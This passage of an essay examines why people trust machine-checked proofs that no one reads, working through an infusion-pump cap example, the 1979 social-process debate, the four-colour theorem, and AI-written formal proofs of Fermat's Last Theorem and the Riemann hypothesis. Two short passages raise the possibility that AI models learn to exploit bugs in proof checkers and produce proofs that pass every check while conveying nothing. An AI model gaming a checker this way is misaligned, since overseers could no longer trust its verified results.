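# Trusting machine-checked proofs of safety properties that no one can read

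## What does a machine-checked proof of a safety property consist of?

A machine-checked proof is a chain of logical steps, each of which a computer program has checked and accepted. Mathematicians build such proofs for theorems whose arguments are too much for human referees to check, and engineers build them for software. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) mention the proofs for a C compiler and the core of an operating system as projects of roughly the same size as their own work in geometry. A safety property, here, is one whose failure could hurt people, such as a limit that a device must never exceed.

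The proof-checking program can accept a proof that no one has read, and nobody could realistically read every step of the largest proofs. What people are justified in believing after the program accepts a proof depends on exactly what it checked. A toy example is enough to show the parts of such a proof.

Suppose an infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. A nurse requests a rate of x millilitres per hour, and before the request reaches the motor the pump's software passes it through a small function:

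cap(x) = min(x, 100)

The designers want no request to push the rate above 100. They express this as a *specification*, a formal statement of a property a system should have. Here the specification is that cap(x) ≤ 100 for every integer x.

An *informal proof* is an argument in ordinary mathematical language that leaves routine steps to the reader. The one-line proof here is that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than either, so min(x, 100) is at most 100.

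### The same argument as a derivation

A *derivation* leaves nothing to the reader. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by a stated rule, and the whole thing starts from definitions and from *axioms*, which are statements that the logic takes as given. Before anyone can derive the cap theorem, "min" needs a definition. Mathlib, the community library for the Lean proof software, defines min(a, b) as a if a ≤ b, and as b otherwise; LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.Defs.LinearOrder* reproduces the code. With that in hand, the one-line argument becomes something like this:

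1. Let x be an arbitrary integer.
2. Replace cap(x) by its definition, min(x, 100), and replace that in turn by "x if x ≤ 100, otherwise 100".
3. Either x ≤ 100 or not. Take the cases separately.
4. Suppose x ≤ 100. The conditional expression then equals x, so the goal becomes x ≤ 100, which is the supposition itself.
5. Suppose instead that x ≤ 100 is false. The expression then equals 100, so the goal becomes 100 ≤ 100. This holds because every number is at most itself.
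6. The cases cover all possibilities, so the inequality holds for x. Since x was arbitrary, it holds for every integer.

Even this is a summary, because step 5 uses the fact that the order on the integers is reflexive, which Lean's libraries prove from their construction of the integers. The numeral 100 needs a construction too. Hales and colleagues explain that in HOL Light, an older proof assistant, "1" inside a theorem stands for a mathematical object, the successor of zero, and not for the 1 of the underlying programming language.

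A proof ultimately rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and treat equivalent objects as identical after grouping them together. Users can add more axioms, but a two-line demonstration in Lean's documentation shows that adopting a false statement as an axiom can make it possible to prove that 2 = 5. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains that Lean therefore tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so that people can audit them.

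People, and now AI systems, rarely write derivations by hand. They use a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, to state theorems and to build and check derivations. Mathlib's proof of the general fact behind the cap theorem is three lines long. It splits into the same two cases and uses a *tactic* on each, a helper program that searches for the missing steps. The tactic's output then goes to the *kernel*, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects derivations. A faulty tactic can waste time or fail, but according to The Lean Language Reference it does not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines of code, with ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. Checkers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes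 one in Lean that allowed a short, bogus proof of the theorem.

A *verifier* is a program that searches for proofs of a certain kind by itself. A checker or verifier is *sound* if everything it accepts is true of the object it reasons about. One that accepted "cap(x) ≤ 99 for every x" would be unsound, since cap(100) is 100. A verifier is *complete* if it can confirm every true property of the kind it handles. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they fail to confirm some true properties but never accept a false one. For example, suppose a verifier tracks only the range in which each quantity lies. For requests between 0 and 200, it works out that cap(x) lies between 0 and 100, and so confirms the limit. But to check that cap(x) − cap(x) is always 0, it subtracts one range from the other, gets a range of −100 to 100, and cannot confirm the property.

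### What the theorem leaves open

The bedside pump is a physical system with a processor and a motor, connected to a patient. The function cap, acting on the integers, is a mathematical model of one part of that system. The derivation shows that the theorem holds for the model, but someone has to argue separately that the model fits the pump.

That separate argument starts with the symbols. The software theorists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson use "designation" to mean an informal description that links a basic formal term to the real world, according to the definitions collected for students in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. For example, "x is the requested rate in millilitres per hour" is a designation. A proof checker's kernel does not examine designations, so the derivation remains valid even if the nurse's screen shows drops per minute.

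The way numbers are stored is a less obvious weak point. The specification covers all the integers, which are unbounded, while a processor usually stores a number in a fixed count of bits. The Lean Language Reference's *Fixed-Precision Integers* gives small examples in which 256 becomes 0 in eight unsigned bits, and the bit pattern for 143 counts as −113 if the type is signed. Suppose a request for 143 reaches the pump as eight bits, and the code treats them as a signed number. The function receives −113 and returns it unchanged because it is under the limit. If the motor's driver then treats the same eight bits as unsigned, the pump runs at 143 millilitres per hour, even though cap never returned a value above 100.

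Real programs have failed in much this way. In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program had a bug, which Bloch had also written into Java's standard library. The program finds the midpoint of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. For lists of about a billion entries, the sum can exceed the largest number the machine type can hold and come out negative. Bentley's reasoning was correct for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but the program's variables do have one.

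The specification is also so weak that a function that always returns 0 satisfies it, and a pump running that function would deliver no drug. The designers can fix this by adding two conditions: cap(x) never exceeds x, and any number that is at most x and at most 100 is also at most cap(x). Mathlib contains proofs that min satisfies both, and together with the original bound, these conditions determine the function completely. But the longer specification is close to a second description of min, so if min was the wrong function to compute, the program and the specification are both wrong.

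Someone chose the number 100 in the specification. That rate may be harmless for one drug and lethal for another, but the derivation is the same for both. In a passage quoted in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of the field of program proofs, treats the specification as a firewall between two concerns. The "correctness problem" is how to design something that meets the specification, and the "pleasantness problem" is whether something that meets it is what we want. Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, thinks the danger lies mostly in the second problem. In a column that egdaylight quotes in a blog post, she attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, and adds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

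In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented a 1960 incident in which an American missile-warning system mistook the rising moon for an attack. Smith concluded that people could not sleep more easily even if all the programs behind automatic missile launches had such proofs. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin calls that conclusion drastic, and traces it to the idea that a design based on a model cannot have a rigorous mathematical verification at all. Ladkin is right to reject that idea. The cap theorem rules out a whole class of mistakes, such as a programmer typing max for min, for every integer at once, which no amount of testing could do. But if the designers of the warning system left the moon out of their model, a proof about the model would not have corrected the omission.

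### Why someone may be unable to inspect a derivation

Anyone can follow the six steps for cap, but proofs of serious theorems can be much harder to follow, as two cases from mathematics show. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the cannonball pyramid. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit, according to Hales (2024) in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Hales responded by organising a formal proof. The second case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of it, written by a team of agents running its Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

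| | Kepler conjecture | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | 300 pages of text and three computer programs | 129 pages |
| Formal proof finished | 2014 | August 2026 |
| Proof assistant | HOL Light, with one part in Isabelle | Lean |
| Length of the formal proof | about 500,000 lines | about 13 million lines |
| Work | about 20 work-years | 11 days |

Line counts are a rough measure. The two projects used different languages, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* puts its count at about 10.5 million excluding generated boilerplate. Machine-written proofs can also be longer than necessary. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, mentions an AI-written formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Pruning on that scale would still leave the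 Fermat proof too long for a person to read. Reading the full proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would take about 450 working days.

Reading the Kepler scripts at the same pace would take under a month, but the scripts are instructions to tactics, not the derivation itself. A mailing-list announcement of the project's completion, signed Mark, put the number of primitive inferences in the billions. Length is not the only obstacle to reading them, because each step is so small that a reader could confirm a thousand in a row and have no idea which part of the geometry they served.

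Other people could manage a passage's length and detail but lack the expertise to judge it. The Fermat derivation contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, many of them in areas of number theory that few mathematicians know well. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe having this problem with work they had commissioned themselves. Their agents produced notes, drafts and formal proofs within weeks. The two researchers expected a full review to take months, and they admitted that they perhaps lacked the ability to judge some of the results.

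Finally, the owner of a proof may keep it private. Anthropic published the whole Fermat proof, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the check again. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had resolved more than 100 further open problems, but it had not yet published the results when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. A manufacturer could similarly announce a proof about a pump and keep the proof and the pump's code private. Running a checker helps when a proof is too long or detailed to read, or when the reader lacks the expertise to judge individual steps, but it requires having the file.

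### Pollack's two questions

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), the computer scientist Robert Pollack imagined being handed computer files said to be a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He advised splitting the problem of believing the proof in two.

The question "Is it a theorem?" is whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system. This is a formal question, so a machine can settle it if there is reason to trust the machine. Pollack suggested rechecking the derivation with a simple, independent program that is short enough for a person to read and understand.

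The question "What theorem is it?" is about whether the formula at the end of the derivation means what people claim it means. No machine can settle this, because it requires comparing the formula with an idea in someone's head. But a person who wants to settle it can skip nearly all of the proof. According to Pollack, they need to read only the formal statement, the definitions it rests on, and any outstanding assumptions. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, The Lean Language Reference now makes the same distinction between having a valid proof and knowing what its statement means.

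For famous theorems, people need to read little to check what has been proved. In the Fermat proof, people wrote only one of the 13 million lines, the statement of the goal. The Kepler statement fits in a sentence: for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every radius r of at least 1, a ball of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the packing's centres. Pollack could therefore argue that checking what a formal theorem means is no harder than checking what an ordinary one means.

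That argument is harder to sustain for safety properties, where misstated theorems are a real hazard. The statement of a theorem about a program includes the program itself, a definition of what each instruction in the programming language does, and the designers' assumptions about the hardware. A reader has to read all of this. Fermat's Last Theorem also has a plain-language version that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries, and a reader can compare the formula with it. The pump's designers have no such version until they or the hospital decide what counts as a safe rate for each drug.

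## Why do people accept proofs they have not checked themselves?

Very few of the people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have read its 129-page proof, and most of them believed it long before anyone had a machine-checked version. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Lawrence Paulson (2023), the computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, points out that doing mathematics today means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why mathematicians should not trust some software as well. The answer depends on why mathematicians trust each other's work, and on whether those reasons also apply to a proof that nobody reads.

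### How readers come to believe an informal proof

A reader of an informal proof has to fill in some of the steps it leaves out. If a paper asserts that B follows from A and the reader does not see why, the reader looks for a statement A₁ that follows from A, then another that follows from A₁, until the chain reaches B. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, by the computer scientist Andrzej Pelc (2014), discusses a passage in which the philosopher Yehuda Rav described this process. Rav added that the process has no fixed stopping point. A student may need a further step between A and A₁ where a specialist needs none.

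Nobody checks every line of a proof. Readers work through the steps that look doubtful and skim the rest, and experienced ones choose where to look partly by what Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao call smell in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). Smell is the impression a mathematician forms of how convincing an argument is before checking individual steps. Part of a good smell is a clear strategy, which lets the reader see which part of the argument is difficult and which parts are routine. Klowden and Tao think this gives some protection against errors, because a single wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but someone can probably repair it if the strategy is sound.

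Readers also test claims on examples. According to Euler's formula, from 1750, a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid on a square base, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. A few such examples make the formula hard to doubt, but it fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it, where 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and for a picture frame, where the result is 0. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, use the example to show how an assumption can go unnoticed. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians argued for another hundred years before they had a definition that excluded the exceptions.

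Referees give less protection against errors than outsiders tend to suppose. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, cites one mathematician's opinion that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Interviews with journal editors suggest that they judge a paper's importance first, and that the later check for correctness guarantees nothing. Refereeing can work very well. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. But that result was exceptionally important and had unusually expert readers.

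An author's reputation can even discourage checking. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Fukui explains that the error survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Anyone who cited the paper inherited the faulty lemma. Authors without a reputation may also struggle to get their proofs checked. When Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper on a famous problem about magic squares, a reviewer declined to look for the error because proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden error and few experts would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested formalising the argument in Lean instead. Fukui did so with the help of AI agents and found a claim that the manuscript had never proved.

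### Betting on theorems

Pelc devised a thought experiment to show what people rely on when they cannot check a proof. Someone offers you a bet on a theorem. You pay $10,000 if anyone convincingly shows within a year that the theorem as stated is false, and you receive $10,000 otherwise. Pelc considered six theorems and took the bet on only two.

| Theorem | Bet? | Pelc's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Your own result, just submitted | No | Referees often find a missing assumption |
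| A brilliant student's thesis result, newly published in a good journal | No | Too few people have used it yet |
| A minor result with a complicated proof, in obscure proceedings from 1970 | No | Perhaps only the author has ever read it |
| The classification of finite simple groups | No | The proof fills about 500 papers and has had serious gaps |
| Pythagoras' theorem | Yes | Countless people have checked its short proofs |
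| The Riemann mapping theorem | Yes | It is old, important and much used |

Pelc had never seen a proof of the Riemann mapping theorem, a basic result about reshaping regions of the plane, yet would bet on it without hesitation. He would not bet on a theorem of his own, even though he had gone through its proof line by line. He trusts a long record of use by other people more than his own checking. Such a record can take a long time to become reliable, though. Riemann's own proof of 1851 relied on hypotheses that fail in some cases, and the first correct proof came in 1912.

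The bet is an imperfect measure of belief, because the bettor loses only if someone exposes the mistake within a year. Nobody is likely to look at the obscure theorem from 1970, so it is a rather good bet. Pelc admits that someone could win the money by betting on a false theorem. The refusal to bet on the 1970 theorem does show that an absence of known errors reassures people only if they think somebody has looked for them.

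### The argument of 1979

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof on its own does little to make people confident in a theorem. Confidence grows as the mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If the theorem survives, confidence grows further as readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it, connect it to other fields and use it. De Millo and colleagues called this a social process, and thought that it exposes mathematicians' errors and that formal logic does not. They used this view to attack program verification, then a young field that aimed to prove mathematically that programs were correct.

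"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's work, but neither could. Expert reading had not settled the dispute, and the evidence shifted only when a third group produced an independent proof that agreed with the Americans. The Japanese group then withdrew to reconsider.

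The social process depends on people's interest. De Millo and colleagues quote an estimate that mathematicians were publishing 200,000 theorems a year. They could attend only to the simplest and most attractive ones. Proofs about programs lack this appeal. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, explain it to a friend or adapt it to another problem, so it could never gain credibility gradually, and people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

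They also objected that there is a gap between informal requirements and a formal specification, and that real specifications are enormous and change all the time. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Since changing a single line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over from one version to the next.

De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. Later proofs for a C compiler and the core of an operating system showed that they were wrong. Their argument about belief does not depend on this prediction, because engineers can produce a proof that nobody has good reason to trust.

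### The replies

*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), the collection of letters that the journal printed that November, opens with several pages of congratulations from readers. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs about programs, objected that a "general election" could not decide whether a theorem was correct. He argued that a program is a mathematical object, so people can reason about it mathematically, and that trying it on a few cases is like testing a theorem in geometry by drawing diagrams. He accepted the fallible standards of working mathematicians, and proposed that the journal hold programmers to them by asking for an argument that each published program is correct.

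A much longer letter from another supporter of verification went through the paper point by point. Its best reply is a comparison with compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. People once did this translation by hand, and some objected when machines took over. The machines' output was long and humourless, and nobody would ever read it. Programmers came to trust compilers anyway, and the writer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

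The letter also answered the claim that proofs do not carry over. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and changing one subroutine does not affect most of the other proofs. The writer also gave a counterexample to the claim that nobody gets excited about verification. After failing to help a colleague prove that a sorting program always stops, the writer thought of the answer a mile down the motorway and turned round to deliver it.

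The writer largely agreed with De Millo and colleagues about specifications, and thought mistakes in the specification usually outnumber mistakes in meeting it. A verified program might still send a customer a cheque for $0.00 because the specification didn't forbid it.

In a later note on that *Letter to the Editor (1979)*, Lamport wrote that the paper had made some excellent observations, but that it had contrasted a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification with a version of verification that only naive people believed in. Lamport conceded that there had been quite a few such people.

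In 1997, Pollack addressed the weakest step of the 1979 argument, the inference from "nobody will read it" to "nobody can have grounds to believe it". Pollack agreed that people come to believe proofs through social mechanisms, but thought that independent rechecking provides such mechanisms for formal proofs too. The topologists' dispute supports this, because a fresh derivation moved it forward rather than a closer reading. The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because programmers see their compiled programs run every day and notice when something breaks, while a false theorem about a rare hazard might go unnoticed for years.

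### The 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to OpenAI figures cited in the mathematician Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Within weeks, DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, called the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argued that producing an argument now takes almost no effort, but the attention needed to absorb one is as scarce as ever, so most of the papers will never go through the process that turns a claim into knowledge.

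Their strongest point is about specification. A model that makes a subtle mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean can produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement. An earlier OpenAI release, of ten results in August 2026, illustrates the work of checking for such mistakes. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured 20.6 megabytes of checked proofs against 55.6 kilobytes of statements for people to audit. The statements were short, but they contained 218 definitions written specially for the release, and four weeks later experts were still disputing whether one of the ten formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did.

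The problem is much smaller when the definitions are old. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, written with Anthropic's Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui recounts that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. They could do this because people had put the statement into Mathlib years earlier. The proof also disproves DeMillo and Lipton's forecast that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The comparison is discouraging for safety, since the specification of a new device is bound to contain many new definitions.

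The regress argument is that a checker is also a program, so trusting the proof means trusting the checker, then the compiler that built it, then the operating system, and so on. One of the letter writers of 1979 had already asked whether anyone would believe a verifier that had verified itself. DeMillo and Lipton also cite recent bugs in Lean, which are real, and OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers. The withdrawals do not support their argument, because three of the papers were retracted over a sign error, which formal checking is good at catching, and those three came with no Lean code. About 45 per cent of the 722 papers did come with some, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

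DeMillo and Lipton also list the AI model's reasoning among the things a reader has to trust. But if the kernel works, the reader can ignore where the derivation came from, even if a faulty tactic produced it. The worry makes more sense if a model has learned to look for bugs in the checker. Still, every method of checking relies on something unchecked, including reading, which depends on the reader's memory and eyesight. An early review of one of OpenAI's August results reported an error that turned out to be in the reviewer's copy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, turning a probability of failure into one of success. It is therefore more useful to compare methods by how often each goes wrong and how likely anyone is to notice.

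DeMillo and Lipton argue that even with a perfect specification and a perfect checker, a proof nobody can read is effectively useless, because mathematicians value a proof for the ideas they can take from it. The evidence so far is against the strong version of this claim. One August proof constructs an infinite group of a previously unknown kind, and Sienicki and Sienicki found that other mathematicians had already used its mechanism to build further examples. OpenAI's staff had prepared readable manuscripts for the ten August results, so this does not show that anyone can learn from a raw derivation. But an unreadable derivation may later be made readable. Five days after Alpöge's release, someone had cut the Riemann proof to 112,827 lines, and a 265-page guide soon followed, although readers must take thirteen of the steps on trust.

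DeMillo and Lipton end with a challenge to pick one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions from the floor. This is a good test of whether anybody understands a result, but a presenter could fail it even if the theorem is true.

### The four-colour theorem and the empirical element

Mathematicians had a version of this dispute fifty years ago, over the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. A proof published in 1879 stood for eleven years before someone found a fatal flaw. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced a correct proof in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of 1,936 arrangements of countries and argued that this map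 must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that every arrangement on the list is "reducible", meaning that if a certain smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so can the original. The smaller map can be, because the original is the smallest map that needs a fifth colour. So four colours are enough for the original too, which is a contradiction.

People worried about bugs in the program Appel and Haken used to prove the four color theorem, but nobody seemed to mind the manual work the proof also required. Paulson notes that about ten thousand cases had to be examined by hand, and that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of that work.

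In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment. Mathematicians expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and take in the whole argument, but nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who find their colleague Simon so brilliant that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He argued that "by computer" has the same form. If it is more respectable, that is because people have good evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence is about the physical world, like a physicist's evidence that an instrument works.

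Paulson accepts that people have to take such proofs somewhat on faith, but denies that mathematics has become empirical. In 2023 extensive calculations suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Paulson is right that this is a different kind of argument, because the calculations covered only some cases, while Appel and Haken's program covered every case on its list. But Tymoczko was concerned with how anyone knows that the program did so, and that knowledge does depend on physical evidence. The classification of finite simple groups makes Tymoczko's position harder to defend. According to Fukui, no referee ever read the whole proof, so anyone who believes it also relies on evidence about reliability, in this case the reliability of other people.

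The philosopher Tyler Burge resisted Tymoczko's conclusion on other grounds. In *Content Preservation* (1993), he argued that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. They need not first collect evidence that the speaker is reliable. Burge extended this argument to computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). In his account, eyesight gives a person access to a result on a screen but is no part of the justification for it. Memory plays a similar role when a mathematician works through a long proof on paper. A person could therefore rely on a machine, much as they rely on testimony, and still know a theorem the way people know mathematics.

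Burge's entitlement lapses when there is reason for doubt, and in 2026 there is some, because people have found bugs in checkers and AI systems may have learned to exploit them. Someone who knows this needs to find out which checker accepted the proof and whether other checkers agree, which are empirical questions. The entitlement also requires people to understand what they accept, which is easy for the four-colour theorem but much harder for a statement that includes an entire program.

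Pollack wanted believing a machine-checked proof to be no different in principle from believing an ordinary one, but he conceded part of Tymoczko's case. A person can read a small checking program, but the program runs on hardware, and confidence in the hardware rests on physics and experiment. Pollack found the contrast with ordinary mathematics a little paradoxical, because people who follow a proof in their heads rely on their nervous systems, yet nobody asks them for a theory of how neurons work.

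Mathematicians adapted by working more like experimental scientists. Klowden and Tao describe how they began to publish code that others could run, confine computations to clearly stated lemmas, and include data for checking that the results made sense. In 2005 a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that the kernel of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, could check. Some proofs since then are much harder for people to check themselves. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) mention a 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples with a 200-terabyte certificate, and another proof with a two-petabyte certificate. They add that sampling helps little at this size, because even billions of samples would be a negligible fraction of the certificate. A reader sampling an informal proof can at least go straight to a step that looks wrong.

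### Warrant and understanding

Much of the disagreement arises because people want a proof to provide both *warrant*, a good reason to believe that the theorem is true, and *understanding*, a grasp of why it is true. A proof can provide warrant without any understanding. Paulson's example is 2^82,589,933 − 1, the largest known prime in mid-2023, which has almost 25 million digits. An enormous calculation gives an excellent reason to believe that it is prime, and there may be nothing more to understand.

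In 1989 a computer search settled a long-standing question in combinatorics by showing that there is no projective plane of order 10, a highly regular pattern of points and lines. The result has major consequences, but there is still no proof of it that a person can read and check in full.

Pelc separated the two with an imaginary registry of theorems. Authors would submit a derivation with every paper, a simple program would check it, and the theorem would receive a number that later authors could cite. Pelc was clear that nobody would learn a new idea from such a registry. But a mathematician who needs an obscure result as a "black box", and has neither the time nor the expertise to read its proof, would have a much better reason to rely on it. Pelc also thought the registry impossible, because nobody had shown that theorems as deep as Fermat's have derivations short enough to check. Now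 that Fermat's Last Theorem has one, the idea looks a good deal less fanciful. (Whether ordinary proofs had been pointing to such derivations all along, as the philosopher Jody Azzouni holds, is a separate dispute.)

Some people think that this kind of warrant is not enough to make something a proof. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede responded to the Riemann result by arguing that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they say that proof is special because it gives reasons to believe a theorem other than trust in somebody. Mathematicians constantly trust each other in practice, but in principle any of them could check a proof alone.

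Anyone with a large enough computer can also check the Riemann proof alone, though they still have to trust the checker. De Toffoli and Duede have identified something this kind of checking does not provide. They are free to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that do provide it, but that doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) quotes William Thurston, who puts the underlying value better: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

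Friedman believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and would not claim to *know* that OpenAI's results are true without studying them. In Friedman's account, deduction is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to, and Lean mechanises the sceptic. Lean fills only part of that role, however, because its kernel just rejects steps that do not follow, while a colleague at a seminar can also object that a definition is odd or that the result looks too good to be true.

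Trusting a machine-checked proof is closer to an appeal to authority in some cases than in others. Someone who reads in a company's press release that Lean accepted a proof is trusting the company, while someone who downloads the files and runs two independent checkers is trusting software that has passed a test it could have failed.

Klowden and Tao worry that an AI system trained only to produce formally correct proofs could write "odorless" ones, which look well written and pass every check but leave the reader with little idea of why the result holds or what else it might apply to. Experienced mathematicians would also lose their usual early warning of a bad argument, because it would no longer smell different from a good one.

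### Which losses matter for safety

DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit, verified or not verified. For a hospital using an infusion pump, that bit may be all it wants from a safety proof, provided the bit is correct and is about the right statement. The patient does not need the proof to contain ideas that can be reused elsewhere in mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton also remark that mathematicians seldom go back and delete the "if" from theorems that assumed a conjecture, because the interesting mathematics is the same either way. But an engineer whose safety argument begins "if the software never requests more than 100 millilitres per hour" cares a great deal about proving that condition.

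Losing the explanation matters when something changes. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the pump's motor. Engineers who know why the old design was safe can check whether that reason still holds. Without an explanation, they can rerun the proof on the new software. If it fails, they may learn little about what to fix. If the change lies outside the formal model, as a new motor might, the proof will succeed as before, even if the pump is no longer safe.

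A theorem about one pump's code also lacks a record of use. Pelc could trust the Riemann mapping theorem with his $10,000 because generations of mathematicians had used it and would have noticed if it were false. Independent checkers can replace some of the rereading that mathematicians would do, but only tests on actual pumps can replace the record of use.

De Millo and colleagues also warned that designers who are sure a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers expected every program to have a proof and therefore made no special provision for handling errors at run time. The example shows the attitude but not an accident resulting from it. Still, it is easy to imagine the same attitude in a company that has just paid for a proof, so the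 pump should keep its alarm even with a proof.

The most serious loss is that of readers who question the premises. Someone reading the one-line proof about the cap function might well wonder how the motor stores its numbers, which a kernel does not check. People can still ask about this if they read the specification, but the specification for a real device may have as many special cases as the French railway's payroll. De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would read the proofs because they were so dull. Machines can now check the proofs, but somebody still has to read the specification, which is also dull.

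## Do ordinary proofs point to mechanical derivations?

Mathematicians relied on informal proofs for more than two thousand years before proof assistants existed. Many now hold that a good informal proof indicates that a mechanical derivation exists. If they are right, a machine-checked proof supplies the derivation people were already relying on, and trusting one is a small step. Otherwise, people had some other reason to believe informal proofs, and the long success of those proofs is little help in deciding how far to trust a machine-checked proof that nobody has read.

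### The standard view

The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1986. He called a proof rigorous if someone has written it, or could write it, in a formal language as a chain of inferences that starts from the usual axioms of set theory and follows a stated rule at each step. He added that practically nobody writes proofs out this way, and that an ordinary proof is a sketch with enough detail to make translating it into a formal proof routine.

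In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, the philosopher Yacin Hamami calls this the standard view and describes it as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. He traces it to Mac Lane's 1934 doctoral thesis, which listed about twenty rules for the routine steps in proofs, such as "substitute the definitions". Mac Lane observed that many proofs could be shortened to a list of the rules to apply. Bourbaki, a group of mainly French mathematicians who published under one name, spread a similar idea. In Bourbaki's account, mathematicians add detail until experience tells them that finishing the translation into a formal language would be only "an exercise of patience", and they add more if someone doubts the result.

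The one-line proof about the pump's cap function passes this test, because anyone with a little training can expand "the smaller of two numbers is never greater than either" into the six steps of the derivation. Proofs in every subject have to meet the same formal standard, whether they are about knots or prime numbers.

### What it means to indicate a derivation

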